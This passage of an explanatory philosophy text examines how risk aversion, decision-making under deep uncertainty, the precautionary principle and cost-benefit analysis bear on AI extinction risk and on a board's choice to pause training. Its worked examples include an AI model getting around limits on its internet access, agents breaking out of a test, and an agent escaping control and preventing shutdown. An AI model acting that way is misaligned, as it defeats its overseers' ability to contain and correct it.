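But it can change a longtermist's priorities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that, even if longtermists are right about what is valuable, a risk-averse theory may favour hastening extinction over preventing it. To see how, suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that if humanity survives there is a 70% chance of a long happy future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a long miserable one worth −100. The expected value of survival is

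0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40.

For the cautious person with r(p) = p², it is

−100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2,

so she would rank extinction slightly above survival. She would need the happy future to have a probability above 71% before she preferred survival, while someone who maximises expected value needs only 50%. Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to hasten extinction, and many readers will see the result as a reason to reject one of the assumptions behind it.

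The result depends heavily on how likely the miserable future is. If its probability is 1%, survival is worth 96 even to the cautious person. If survival could never be worse than extinction, risk aversion can strengthen the usual longtermist advice. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a safety programme raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%. This adds 1 unit of expected value, but 1.81 units for the cautious person, because 0.91² − 0.9² = 0.0181. Greaves and MacAskill claim that their argument holds under plausible forms of risk aversion, and it does in cases like this one.

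For AI, risk aversion may mainly change which catastrophe is most important to prevent. If life under a tyranny that AI made permanent would be worse than no life at all, a risk-averse longtermist should put more effort into preventing that future and less into preventing extinction.

### If the danger never ends

The arguments so far take a vast future for granted if humanity survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that humanity has the same probability *r* of dying out in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving the first two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

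v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4*v*.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks as they were. We have raised the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. If humanity does survive it, this century and those that follow are worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

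The gain is the additional chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk *r* cancels out. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a given fraction prevents extinction more often, but humanity will also probably die out sooner afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 20% or 0.01%. Even removing it completely would be worth only one century. This is awkward for longtermists who stress how dangerous the world is, because the danger also shortens the future they hope to protect.

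A fraction of a century can still be worth a great deal. Suppose that a century contains 10 billion lives and that the risk from all causes is 20%. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, so it is worth

10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁰/0.2 = 500,000 lives,

or 0.05 lives per $100. That is about twice as good as mosquito nets, but it is a tiny part of the trillion lives in their main estimate. Thorstad's result therefore removes the astronomical numbers without showing that the work is a waste of money.

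Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be better than this one. If the first century is worth *v*, the second 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, cutting the present risk gains *fv*/*r* instead of *fv*. With a 20% risk, this is only five times as much.

Their better reply is that the present is unusually dangerous, and the risk will fall once people learn to control the weapons and machines they have made. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century, if the risk stays at 20% until the dangerous period ends and then drops to a lower level for good.

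| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.88*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.36*v* | 27*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.13*v* | 3*v* |

If the danger never ended, the gain would be 0.1*v*. To get a very large gain, longtermists need the dangerous period to end within a few centuries and the later risk to be extremely low. A drop in risk from 20% to 1% would be remarkable, but even if it came at the end of this century, the gain would be only 2*v*.

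AI itself could end the danger. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a superintelligent system that could copy itself and monitor all of society. Such a system might stop anyone from building a deadly virus for millions of years. But they mention these powers to explain how a tyranny could last forever, and survival under such a tyranny might not be worth having.

A longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. If she gives a 1% chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, that possibility alone adds 1.6*v* to her estimate, sixteen times as much as a constant risk would give her. But the same reasoning works for much smaller chances. A later risk of one in a billion per century would raise the gain to about 16 million *v*, and a one in a million chance of that would still add 16*v*. She is then relying again on a tiny probability of an enormous future,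 so she needs an answer to the problem of fanaticism.

### Is the risk from AI tiny?

Many estimates of the total risk from AI are too high for fanaticism to be an issue. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgements of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI tended to lie between 1% and 10%, and they chose 0.1% as a cautious minimum. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits. All these figures rest on judgement, but ordinary theories of rationality are enough to justify concern about a 1% chance of disaster.

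The probability that one's own action makes the difference is usually much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill compare it with everyday precautions. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for the ride isn't fanatical. A government that spends $1 billion to lower the risk from AI by 1 in 100,000 is acting on a larger probability. For an individual who gives $10,000 and lowers the risk by one in ten billion, the closest precedent they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive. That lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine their argument, partly because they trust their intuitions about governments more than their intuitions about very low probabilities.

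A developer's position is closer to the government's than to the donor's. Suppose that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, as the median specialist in the 2022 tournament thought, and that this risk is spread evenly over 300 major releases. Each release then carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times that of the 35-mile bicycle ride. Even a company that rejects fanaticism would have to argue that the specialists are badly wrong or that its own model is much safer than average before it could dismiss its release as a negligible risk.

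## How can a choice be justified when no probability can be trusted?

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a single AI release combined a median guess from 2022 with an invented number of releases. If a company's directors put it straight into a calculation, they would be treating their decision like a roulette bet, where players know every possible result and its odds. Hansson thinks most real decisions are more like an expedition into an unknown jungle, where travellers don't know the odds and may not even know what the dangers are. He calls treating such decisions like casino bets the *tuxedo fallacy*. The name refers to what people wear to a casino, as reatch's *The Tuxedo Fallacy* explains.

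Even a careful estimate can be far off. The 1975 American study of reactor safety predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor running for one year). Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, compares this with the record of ten meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor years, or one in 1,500. The study's rate implied fewer than one meltdown over that period. The comparison is a little unfair to the study, because the record includes Soviet and Japanese reactors, and several reactors failed together at Fukushima. Still, an error of the same size would turn the AI company's 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 750, and a new model has no operating record.

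Hansson thinks some of engineers' older habits deal with uncertainty better than probabilities do, though he doesn't want engineers to give up probabilities. They build a beam to carry several times the load they expect, and they add a second barrier in case the first one fails. These habits also protect people against dangers that nobody has listed. When testing a model, an AI company could similarly cut it off from the internet, monitor it and let an outsider stop the test, without first calculating which of these measures it needs. But a capable AI agent, unlike a load on a beam, might search for weaknesses and find one way around several barriers.

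### Pause or continue?

Suppose a company is halfway through training a new model, which already performs much better than the company's last one. In a recent test, the new model got around a limit on its internet access. The directors must decide whether to continue or to pause for six months while their staff study the model and improve the safeguards. Some real AI companies did pause training in 2026.

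All four of Hansson's kinds of great uncertainty occur here. To begin with, the directors don't have a complete list of options. They could also continue without giving the model internet access, train a smaller model, or pause only if two rivals do the same. Hansson (2018) adds in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty* that people often start without knowing exactly what they are deciding, when they should decide it, or what would count as success. The directors may not have settled whether they are deciding about one training run or all later ones. If they pause, they also need to say what result would end the pause.

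They also don't know everything that could follow from each option. They can imagine the model breaking into other companies' systems, or a rival overtaking them during a pause, but they can't be sure these outcomes matter most.

The directors also don't know whom to rely on. The safety researchers recommend a pause, while the engineers who run the training say the problem is easy to fix. The directors can't check either claim themselves. Outside experts would be more independent, but they know less about this model.

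Finally, the directors don't know which values to apply. They may agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to weigh patients who need new medicines against outsiders whose computers the model might attack, or living people against future generations.

Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn point out in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that policymakers can't always wait until researchers have reliable probabilities, and often have good reason to act sooner. In this case, waiting doesn't postpone the decision, because training will either continue or pause while the directors wait, and those are the two options they are choosing between.

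### Arguments from mere possibility

Without probabilities, people argue about what could happen. One director says the model could escape and kill everyone, so the company should stop. Another says the model could lead to a cure for cancer, so the company should continue. Both are making what Hansson calls *mere possibility arguments*, which recommend or oppose an action because of a possible result, with no claim about how probable it is.

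Evidence can improve some of these arguments. A smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him may answer that he has read the same about eggs in newspapers. Unlike the directors, his friend has a statistic to reply with. About half of smokers die early because of smoking, whereas the danger from eggs is quite uncertain.

An argument of this kind can still be good enough to act on. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. There is no reason to think the pistol is loaded, but he should listen to anyone who says that it could be, because he gives up nothing worth having by putting it down. The argument is much weaker when someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ because the devices could turn out to be toxic after years of use. The devices could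 also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so patients might lose a great deal if the research stopped.

Anyone can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action, or failure to act, could cause a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson would normally leave these possibilities out, much as Greaves does in cases of simple cluelessness. He warns in particular against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already mentioned, and against picking the ones that support what we already believe. He proposes two tests to guard against these mistakes.

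To apply the *test of alternative effects*, we look for an opposite effect of the same action. A warning that an action can lead to something bad fails if the action can also lead to something good that is no less plausible and at least as important. For example, critics of nanotechnology feared that armies would attack with flying robots the size of insects. But if such robots are possible, governments could also use them to gather intelligence, and reliable intelligence might make war less likely. The critics could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and their opponents could reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle this dispute. He values the test because it makes people examine the assumptions behind their arguments.

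In the company's case, one warning is that the finished model could help criminals break into hospital computers. A director can reply that it could also help hospitals find and repair the weak points first. If the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, they cancel out, and between them they give no reason either to pause or to continue.

The test is less convincing when nobody can compare the plausibility of two stories, because Hansson then treats neither as less plausible than the other. Suppose the warning is that the model could cause human extinction, and a director replies that it could prevent extinction by stopping a pandemic. It may be impossible to give either story a probability, but we can still compare how much we must assume for each, so they don't necessarily cancel out. The pause would matter in the second story only if a pandemic that would otherwise kill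 everyone came just when six months made the difference, and no existing model was good enough to stop it. The first story also needs several further steps, but it starts from something the model has already done.

The *test of alternative causes* is whether the same result is just as possible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology could widen the gap between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that this is equally true of any useful new technology, so it isn't a specific objection to nanotechnology. Some enthusiasts promised cheap ways to remove salt from seawater, but another technology might do this just as well. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do it, the promise supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

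The second director's appeal to a cure for cancer has the same weakness. Existing models or ordinary laboratory work might also find a cure, so he needs to explain what the new model would contribute.

The director could also use the test to answer the warning about loss of control by arguing, as developers usually do, that a rival will build an equally dangerous model anyway. This works only if a catastrophe is no less plausible when the company pauses. If both companies continue, either could lose control of a model, and a pause removes one of these two dangers for six months. He would therefore have to show that the pause makes the rival more dangerous by about as much as it makes his own company safer. That could happen if the rival is careless and the pause gives it the lead, but the existence of a rival isn't enough to show it.

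### Which possibilities are the most serious?

The company might lose control of its model, or a careless rival might take the lead. Both possibilities are specific enough to deserve more attention. Hansson's criteria for judging how serious such possibilities are include novelty, a lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems in balance.

Novelty matters because nobody has seen what a new thing does. When physicists were about to start a powerful new particle accelerator, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. The physicists could answer that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth had survived. The company has no comparable evidence about a model far more capable than any earlier one. If the new model were only slightly better than the last, the directors could rely much more on what they already knew.

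When a danger is limited in space or time, people elsewhere or later can help the victims and learn from the mistake. A fire in a data centre, for example, is over in a day. But if a model copied itself to computers in many countries, it could do harm in any of them, and nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy. The effects of extinction would be permanent.

In a complex system such as an ecosystem or a financial market, a small disturbance can spread in ways nobody could have predicted, and removing the original cause may not restore the balance. This is a reason not to give a poorly understood AI system control over trading or an electricity grid.

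By all three criteria, losing control of the model is a serious possibility. A six-month delay is much more familiar, and it is temporary. It could still have permanent effects, for example if the rival used its lead to establish a lasting tyranny, but that would take several more steps. However, the criteria don't prove that the company should pause. The printing press and the internet also met them, since both were new, spread around the world and disturbed complex societies. A possibility that meets the criteria deserves closer study, but its benefits still count.

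### Hypothetical retrospection

To reach an actual decision, Hansson recommends *hypothetical retrospection*. We imagine looking back on a choice after each of the ways it could have turned out, and we try to find a choice that we could defend every time. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, look for the future developments in which it would be hardest to defend.
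3. Pick a time for looking back at which the options can be compared fairly.
4. From there, judge the choice by the values we hold now and by what we had good reason to believe when we made it.
5. Take an option that is morally acceptable from every viewpoint. If there is none, take the option whose worst verdict is the least bad.

Hansson illustrates the third step with a choice between €10,000 in a month and a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning €30,000 in a year. If we looked back after a month, we would know how the first option had turned out but not the second, so we should look back after a year. Similarly, the directors shouldn't look back at the end of a six-month pause, when they would see its drawbacks but hardly any of its benefits.

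The fourth step keeps the method from becoming a rule for avoiding regret. Suppose you decline to buy shares in a risky company, and they rise enormously. You may regret your decision and still think it was right, given what you knew. Hansson also describes a factory owner who installs a fire alarm in a temporary building. If the alarm never goes off, she can defend buying it because there could have been a fire. If there is a fire, she may wish she had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but she can still defend her choice because a fire was unlikely and she needed the money for other investments.

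The directors can do the same with their own options. Suppose they rate how wrong each choice would look, from 0 (nothing wrong) to 10 (indefensible):

| Option | Nothing goes wrong | The model gets out and people die | A careless rival takes the lead and people die | Worst verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Continue in isolation, with an outside observer | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
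| Pause for six months | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

They give the first option a 3 even if nothing goes wrong, because they would have taken an unnecessary risk with other people's safety, as the reckless driver did. If the model gets out, people die whichever option the directors chose, but the directors would have much less to answer for if they had isolated it or paused first. If *f(a, v)* is the rating of option *a* from viewpoint *v*, the directors should choose the option with the smallest value of

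max *f(a, v)*,

taking the maximum over all viewpoints *v*. Here they should continue in isolation, because its worst rating is only 4. A director who expects the model to get around the isolation might change that 4 to a 6, and then the pause would be best.

The rule resembles maximin, but the ratings measure how wrong a choice was rather than how bad its outcome was. The directors can therefore use whatever probabilities they have. If an accident was extremely unlikely, the choice that led to it is rated less wrong.

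Uncertainty can also be an excuse. If a man knows which of two plays his wife would prefer, he should buy her a ticket for that one, but if he has hardly any idea, he may choose the one he likes. Hansson thinks that uncertainty generally gives people more moral freedom, although it can have other effects. An AI company could easily abuse this, since the less it tested its model, the more freedom it could claim. It therefore seems right to excuse only ignorance that a company couldn't reasonably have reduced, and our directors could reduce theirs by pausing.

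Hansson expects the second step to stop well short of the far future. The further ahead we look, the less we can say about how the options differ, so there is little to defend or regret. That is reasonable for most choices, but extinction would still make a difference after ten thousand years. It would also leave nobody to look back on the choice. Hansson answers this second problem by imagining a judge who shares the decision-maker's moral standards. Such a judge could condemn the directors for the deaths of everyone alive. But the judge would need a view about population ethics to say whether preventing later lives was also wrong, and the method doesn't provide one.

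### Hindsight and circularity

People who know an accident happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, and vividly imagining an accident may have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 factory owners can each buy sprinklers for $1 million, and if none of them do, a fire at one factory will kill two people. The owner of that factory will wish she had bought them. But a rule that spared every owner this regret would make all of them buy sprinklers, at a cost of $1 billion to save two lives.

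Hansson can reply that the owners must also look back from the 999 factories that had no fire, and use only what they knew when they decided. This instruction is right but may be hard to follow. A director who has just pictured patients dying in a hospital may not give much thought to the downsides of an unnecessary pause.

Hansson considers it a defect of expected utility that people rarely rely on it after an accident. Companies either admit they should have done more or blame somebody else, and they almost never call the accident an acceptable result of a policy that does more good than harm. But if hindsight distorts people's judgement, what they say after an accident may be a poor guide to what they should have done before it.

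Another objection is that the method assumes the verdict it is supposed to produce. To fill in the table, the directors have to judge whether each choice would be acceptable given what they know and value today, which is the question they started with. Hansson answers that when people imagine the results of a risk concretely, they think about it more seriously and are more likely to notice who exposed whom to the danger and who benefited.

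This seems a good defence of the method as a way of thinking, and Hansson doesn't present it as a complete moral theory. But two people can follow every step and still disagree. After a fatal accident, a utilitarian director could say that the expected benefits had been large enough, while a colleague who believed in rights could object that the victims had got nothing in return. Hansson had no data on whether the method helps people agree. He did notice that after real accidents, people mostly argue about who should have acted rather than what should have been done.

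### The precautionary principle

Governments often use a simpler rule for uncertain dangers, the *precautionary principle*, which has many versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version about environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, is stricter and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The table applies both versions to the company, along with maximin, a rule some philosophers use to make precaution more exact.

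| Version | Rule | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | If serious or irreversible damage threatens, don't use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Introduce affordable safeguards now |
| Wingspread Statement | Take precautions against a threat of harm even if cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautions, which might include a pause |
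| Reversed burden of proof | Don't go ahead until you have shown that the activity is safe enough | Pause until it has shown this |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the best worst outcome | Depends on the worst outcome of a pause |

Hardly anyone would object to the first rule, and someone who maximises expected value could accept it too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the stronger versions because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, the directors are forbidden to continue, because the model could get out of control, and forbidden to pause, because a careless rival could then build something worse.

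One reply is to demand the same standard of evidence for the dangers of a precaution as for the dangers it is meant to prevent. If the directors count the model's behaviour in the test as a sign of danger, they should look for equally specific signs that a rival is about to overtake them. Hansson's two tests help by removing many of the possibilities that would otherwise rule out every option. But if there is good evidence of a catastrophic danger on both sides, the directors have to compare the two, and they need more than the principle to do so.

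Less dramatic costs count as well. Müller's warning in 2026 that excessive caution has downsides applies even if no rival exists. Suppose a six-month pause would delay medical advances that could have saved 6,000 people, while continuing might kill all eight billion. If the pause removed this danger completely, it would save more lives than it cost, in expectation, as long as the probability of the catastrophe was above

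6,000 / 8,000,000,000,

or about 1 in 1.3 million. If the pause removed only a tenth of the danger, the probability would have to be above 1 in 130,000. The directors can't trust an exact figure, but they may be able to say on which side of this line the danger falls, which is a much easier question. The calculation is no use to them if they can't tell whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely or more likely.

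Maximin doesn't require even this much knowledge, but it is a reasonable rule only in special cases. Rawls named three conditions for using it: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they could hardly accept. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

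The first condition roughly holds for the directors. But extinction is possible whether they continue or pause, since a rival could cause it, so maximin gives them no reason to prefer either option. Maximin better supports a pause by every company at once. The worst outcome might then be that the world stays about as dangerous as it is now, which most people could accept, while continuing might lead to an outcome that nobody could accept. The second condition is still a problem, because some people care a lot about the gains. A six-month delay in advanced AI may not bother a healthy person, but it might matter very much to a patient who will die within that time.

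### Which choices should be judged together?

The directors might adopt a version of the principle with a threshold, such as never taking more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, but they would still have to decide which of their actions to count together. Vredenburgh (2025) raises this problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply to the survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The three philosophers thought a serious accident was more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh strengthens their case by arguing that even politicians who sincerely followed the precautionary principle might have no reason to impose a ban.

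The earlier example assumed 300 releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. The risk from a single release is well below the directors' threshold, and the release may have large benefits. If the politicians judged it on its own, under the principle they should probably allow it, and the principle might even forbid them to stop it. But the whole series has a risk of about 3%, thirty times the threshold, so if they judged all the releases together they should be cautious. The principle doesn't settle whether they should judge the releases separately or together.

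The quarrying firm's blasts raised the same difficulty for deontologists, but Vredenburgh, who draws on work by Johanna Thoma, is more interested in its political effect. It would be hard to stop just before the total reaches the threshold, because the threshold is probably vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. She expects culture and similar influences to determine how far ahead politicians look, and their response to climate change makes her pessimistic.

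One option would be to limit the total risk of the series and divide it among the releases. If 300 releases may together carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, each may carry about 1 in 300,000. But enforcing this would require authority over all the companies, and nobody can estimate such small risks for a new model. Hypothetical retrospection may be more practical. If the 140th release ended in disaster, its makers would have to defend both that release and the habit of judging each release separately, even though they presumably expected there to be others.

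A series of small steps can also do damage even if no single model is dangerous. Vredenburgh adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, such as a nuclear war that a few people could start, and *accumulative* ones, which build up as many connected systems become weaker. Before a financial crisis, banks can reduce their reserves for years without trouble, because a bank that runs short borrows from another. The failures don't lead to stricter rules until so many banks are weak that one shock brings down the system. Similarly, if hospitals, banks and armies all depend on AI, an early accident may not be alarming enough to prompt a ban. She therefore recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use to find out how much a bank could withstand. For our directors, this means considering who will depend on the finished model as well as how it behaves in the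 laboratory.

She also objects morally to waiting for an accident. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope that an accident would win support for a ban would be using the victims merely as a means. A regulator who kept them weak for economic growth might avoid this charge, but humanity's survival would then depend on an accident happening to be bad enough to cause a ban and not bad enough to kill everyone.

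### Uncertainty about morality itself

The directors may agree on all of this and still be unsure which moral theory to follow. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) discusses this problem using the example of a government that must choose between no lockdown, a partial one and a full one during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government gives a 30% probability to utilitarianism being right, 50% to a theory of social justice that protects the most vulnerable, and 20% to a libertarian theory. For simplicity, van de Poel assumes that the government knows what each option would lead to.

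A popular proposal is to score each option under each theory, weight the scores by these probabilities and add them up. With van de Poel's illustrative scores, a full lockdown gets

0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 31,

and the other two options get 26 each. But other rules for combining the theories lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Add up the weighted scores | Full lockdown |
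| Add up weighted rankings instead of scores | Partial lockdown |
| Follow the most probable theory | Full lockdown |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Tie between no lockdown and a full one |
| Choose the option whose lowest score under any theory is highest | No lockdown |

Van de Poel doubts that scores from different theories can be compared. His newer objection is that people who impose a risk on others owe them reasons. If a government defended a lockdown by saying that the calculation supported it, citizens would rightly find this technocratic, because the calculation doesn't show how the reasons behind the different theories combine.

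This objection is fair against a government that offers only the total. But one of our directors could say, "I think continuing is probably permissible, but if I'm wrong about outsiders' rights, it would be a grave wrong, and a pause would do little harm." Outsiders can understand and dispute that reason, and the director who gives it is weighing a moral theory by its probability in much the way that van de Poel rejects.

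He proposes treating moral theories as sources of different reasons that may all be relevant, and adjusting them to one another until they fit together. On this view, moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to look for new options, especially ones that people can change when they know more. He also suggests extending hypothetical retrospection. Hansson has people look back with their present values, but the directors could judge each outcome by several moral theories and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable under even one credible theory.

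In the directors' case, a defender of outsiders' rights would object to continuing as before because outsiders bear a risk without getting enough in return. A longtermist would also object, because of the danger to later generations. Someone who speaks for today's patients would object to a long pause. All three might accept isolated training for a fixed period, with published conditions for stopping, if the company also compensated anyone it harmed. But a longtermist who thinks isolation is likely to fail would still refuse. The directors would then have to find the least unacceptable option by comparing how serious the objections from different theories are. Van de Poel concedes that decision theory may help at this stage.

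## Does the case for caution about AI depend on the far future?

The longtermist on the imagined board objected to further training because of the danger to later generations. A colleague who cared only about people alive today could have objected too, since a catastrophe in the next few years would kill her and everyone she knew. Yet people routinely call extinction a "long-term" concern and contrast it with "near-term" concerns such as biased software.

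### Four meanings of "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things. Problems can differ by degree in the *capabilities* of the AI systems that cause them, in how soon their *impacts* come, and in how *certain* and how *extreme* those impacts are.

One problem is a hiring program that rates women below equally qualified men. Another is a future AI agent that escapes its developer's control and stops people from shutting it down.

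| Dimension | Biased hiring program | Agent that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems are enough | More advanced than today's, though agents already broke out of a test in 2026 |
| Impacts | Begin at once and may last for a whole career | Might begin within a few years, and extinction would be permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high, because auditors can measure the bias | Low, because nobody has seen such a catastrophe |
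| Extremity | Serious for each victim, limited for humanity | Possibly the death of everyone |

The two problems differ greatly in certainty and extremity, but both could begin soon.

People who overlook this can argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, though Bostrom's argument didn't depend on that. They actually disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the danger now.

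Sorting everything into two groups also hides problems that fit neither, such as how today's systems will change people's idea of privacy over several decades.

### An impractical detour

Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, but he now considers it "an impractical detour" in arguments for action on AI. He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI may kill you, your family and everybody else by 2030. Focusing on the near-term risk also avoids the dispute over whether it is a loss if someone never comes into existence.

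Whether he is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is and when it would happen. At a 10% risk of extinction, the expected loss among people now alive is 800 million deaths, which is enough to justify caution without counting future generations. At a risk of one in a billion, the expected loss is eight deaths, which would not justify very costly precautions. And if the catastrophe came in 2150, almost nobody alive today would live to see it. Appealing to future generations is therefore unnecessary only if the danger is fairly close and likely enough to justify the cost of reducing it.

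### Counting only the living

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley compare that cost with the benefit. They ask whether the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter, using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

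1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a programme that includes better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

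1. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. Agencies value a life by what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
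3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and later money counts for 7% less each year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

The programme therefore passes, although most of these choices count against it. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

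The result also fits Hansson's rule better than most cost-benefit calculations do. The programme costs about $1,200 per person and brings a benefit worth just under $2,000 per person, and the people who pay are largely the people in danger. But these are averages, and an 80-year-old would gain fewer years of life than a 20-year-old.

The weakest assumption is that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. To be worth $400 billion, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.062 percentage points, which is a thirtieth of the decade's total risk on Ord's estimates. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third of it. Someone who shares the superforecasters' low estimates could therefore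 reject the programme without caring any less about the people it is meant to save.

AI accounts for only a small part of the budget, at most $10 billion. By the same calculation, this money is well spent if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 65,000. That seems a modest requirement, though someone who suspects that safety research mainly helps companies build stronger models would disagree.

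### What the far future still changes

Longtermists can justify much higher spending. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, extinction would prevent 12,500 lives for every person now alive. A government that counted all these lives equally could pay up to about 12,500 times as much for the same reduction in the risk of extinction. It would have to cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in that risk, and voters would soon replace it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations. If each American gave $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year for refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation.

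They don't expect this restraint to make humanity much less safe, because precautions overlap. In one of their examples, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk of catastrophe is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning system would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

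This reasoning is less convincing for AI, because delay might be one of the most effective precautions and also one of the most harmful to people alive today. Suppose that waiting 20 years for advanced AI would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. A 70-year-old who hopes for new medicines might reasonably prefer not to wait. A longtermist would accept a much longer delay, because 20 years is almost nothing compared with a future that could last a million years.

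Whether future generations count also affects how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors. If only people alive today count, the death of all eight billion is 1.6 times as bad as the death of five billion. Extinction could be thousands of times as bad if later generations count too, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could have children and rebuild. The table uses Ord's estimates and assumes, for simplicity, that a nuclear war would kill five billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

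| This century | Nuclear war | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 10% |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 250 million | 800 million |
| Probability of permanently ruining humanity's prospects | 0.1% | 10% |

The risk from AI is about three times as serious as the risk from nuclear war when measured by deaths among the living, and a hundred times as serious when measured by permanent loss. If a dollar could remove ten times as large a share of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk, someone who counted only the living should spend it on preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist should probably spend it on AI. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because a nuclear war would also leave humanity more vulnerable to later disasters.

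Public opinion on whether extinction is uniquely bad is easy to shift. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Finally, cost-benefit analysis gives little weight to slow dangers. At a 7% discount rate, a benefit of $1.27 trillion that arrives in a hundred years is worth only about $1.5 billion now. Someone who fears that AI will make a tyranny permanent in the next century must rely on the longtermist argument instead.

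### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

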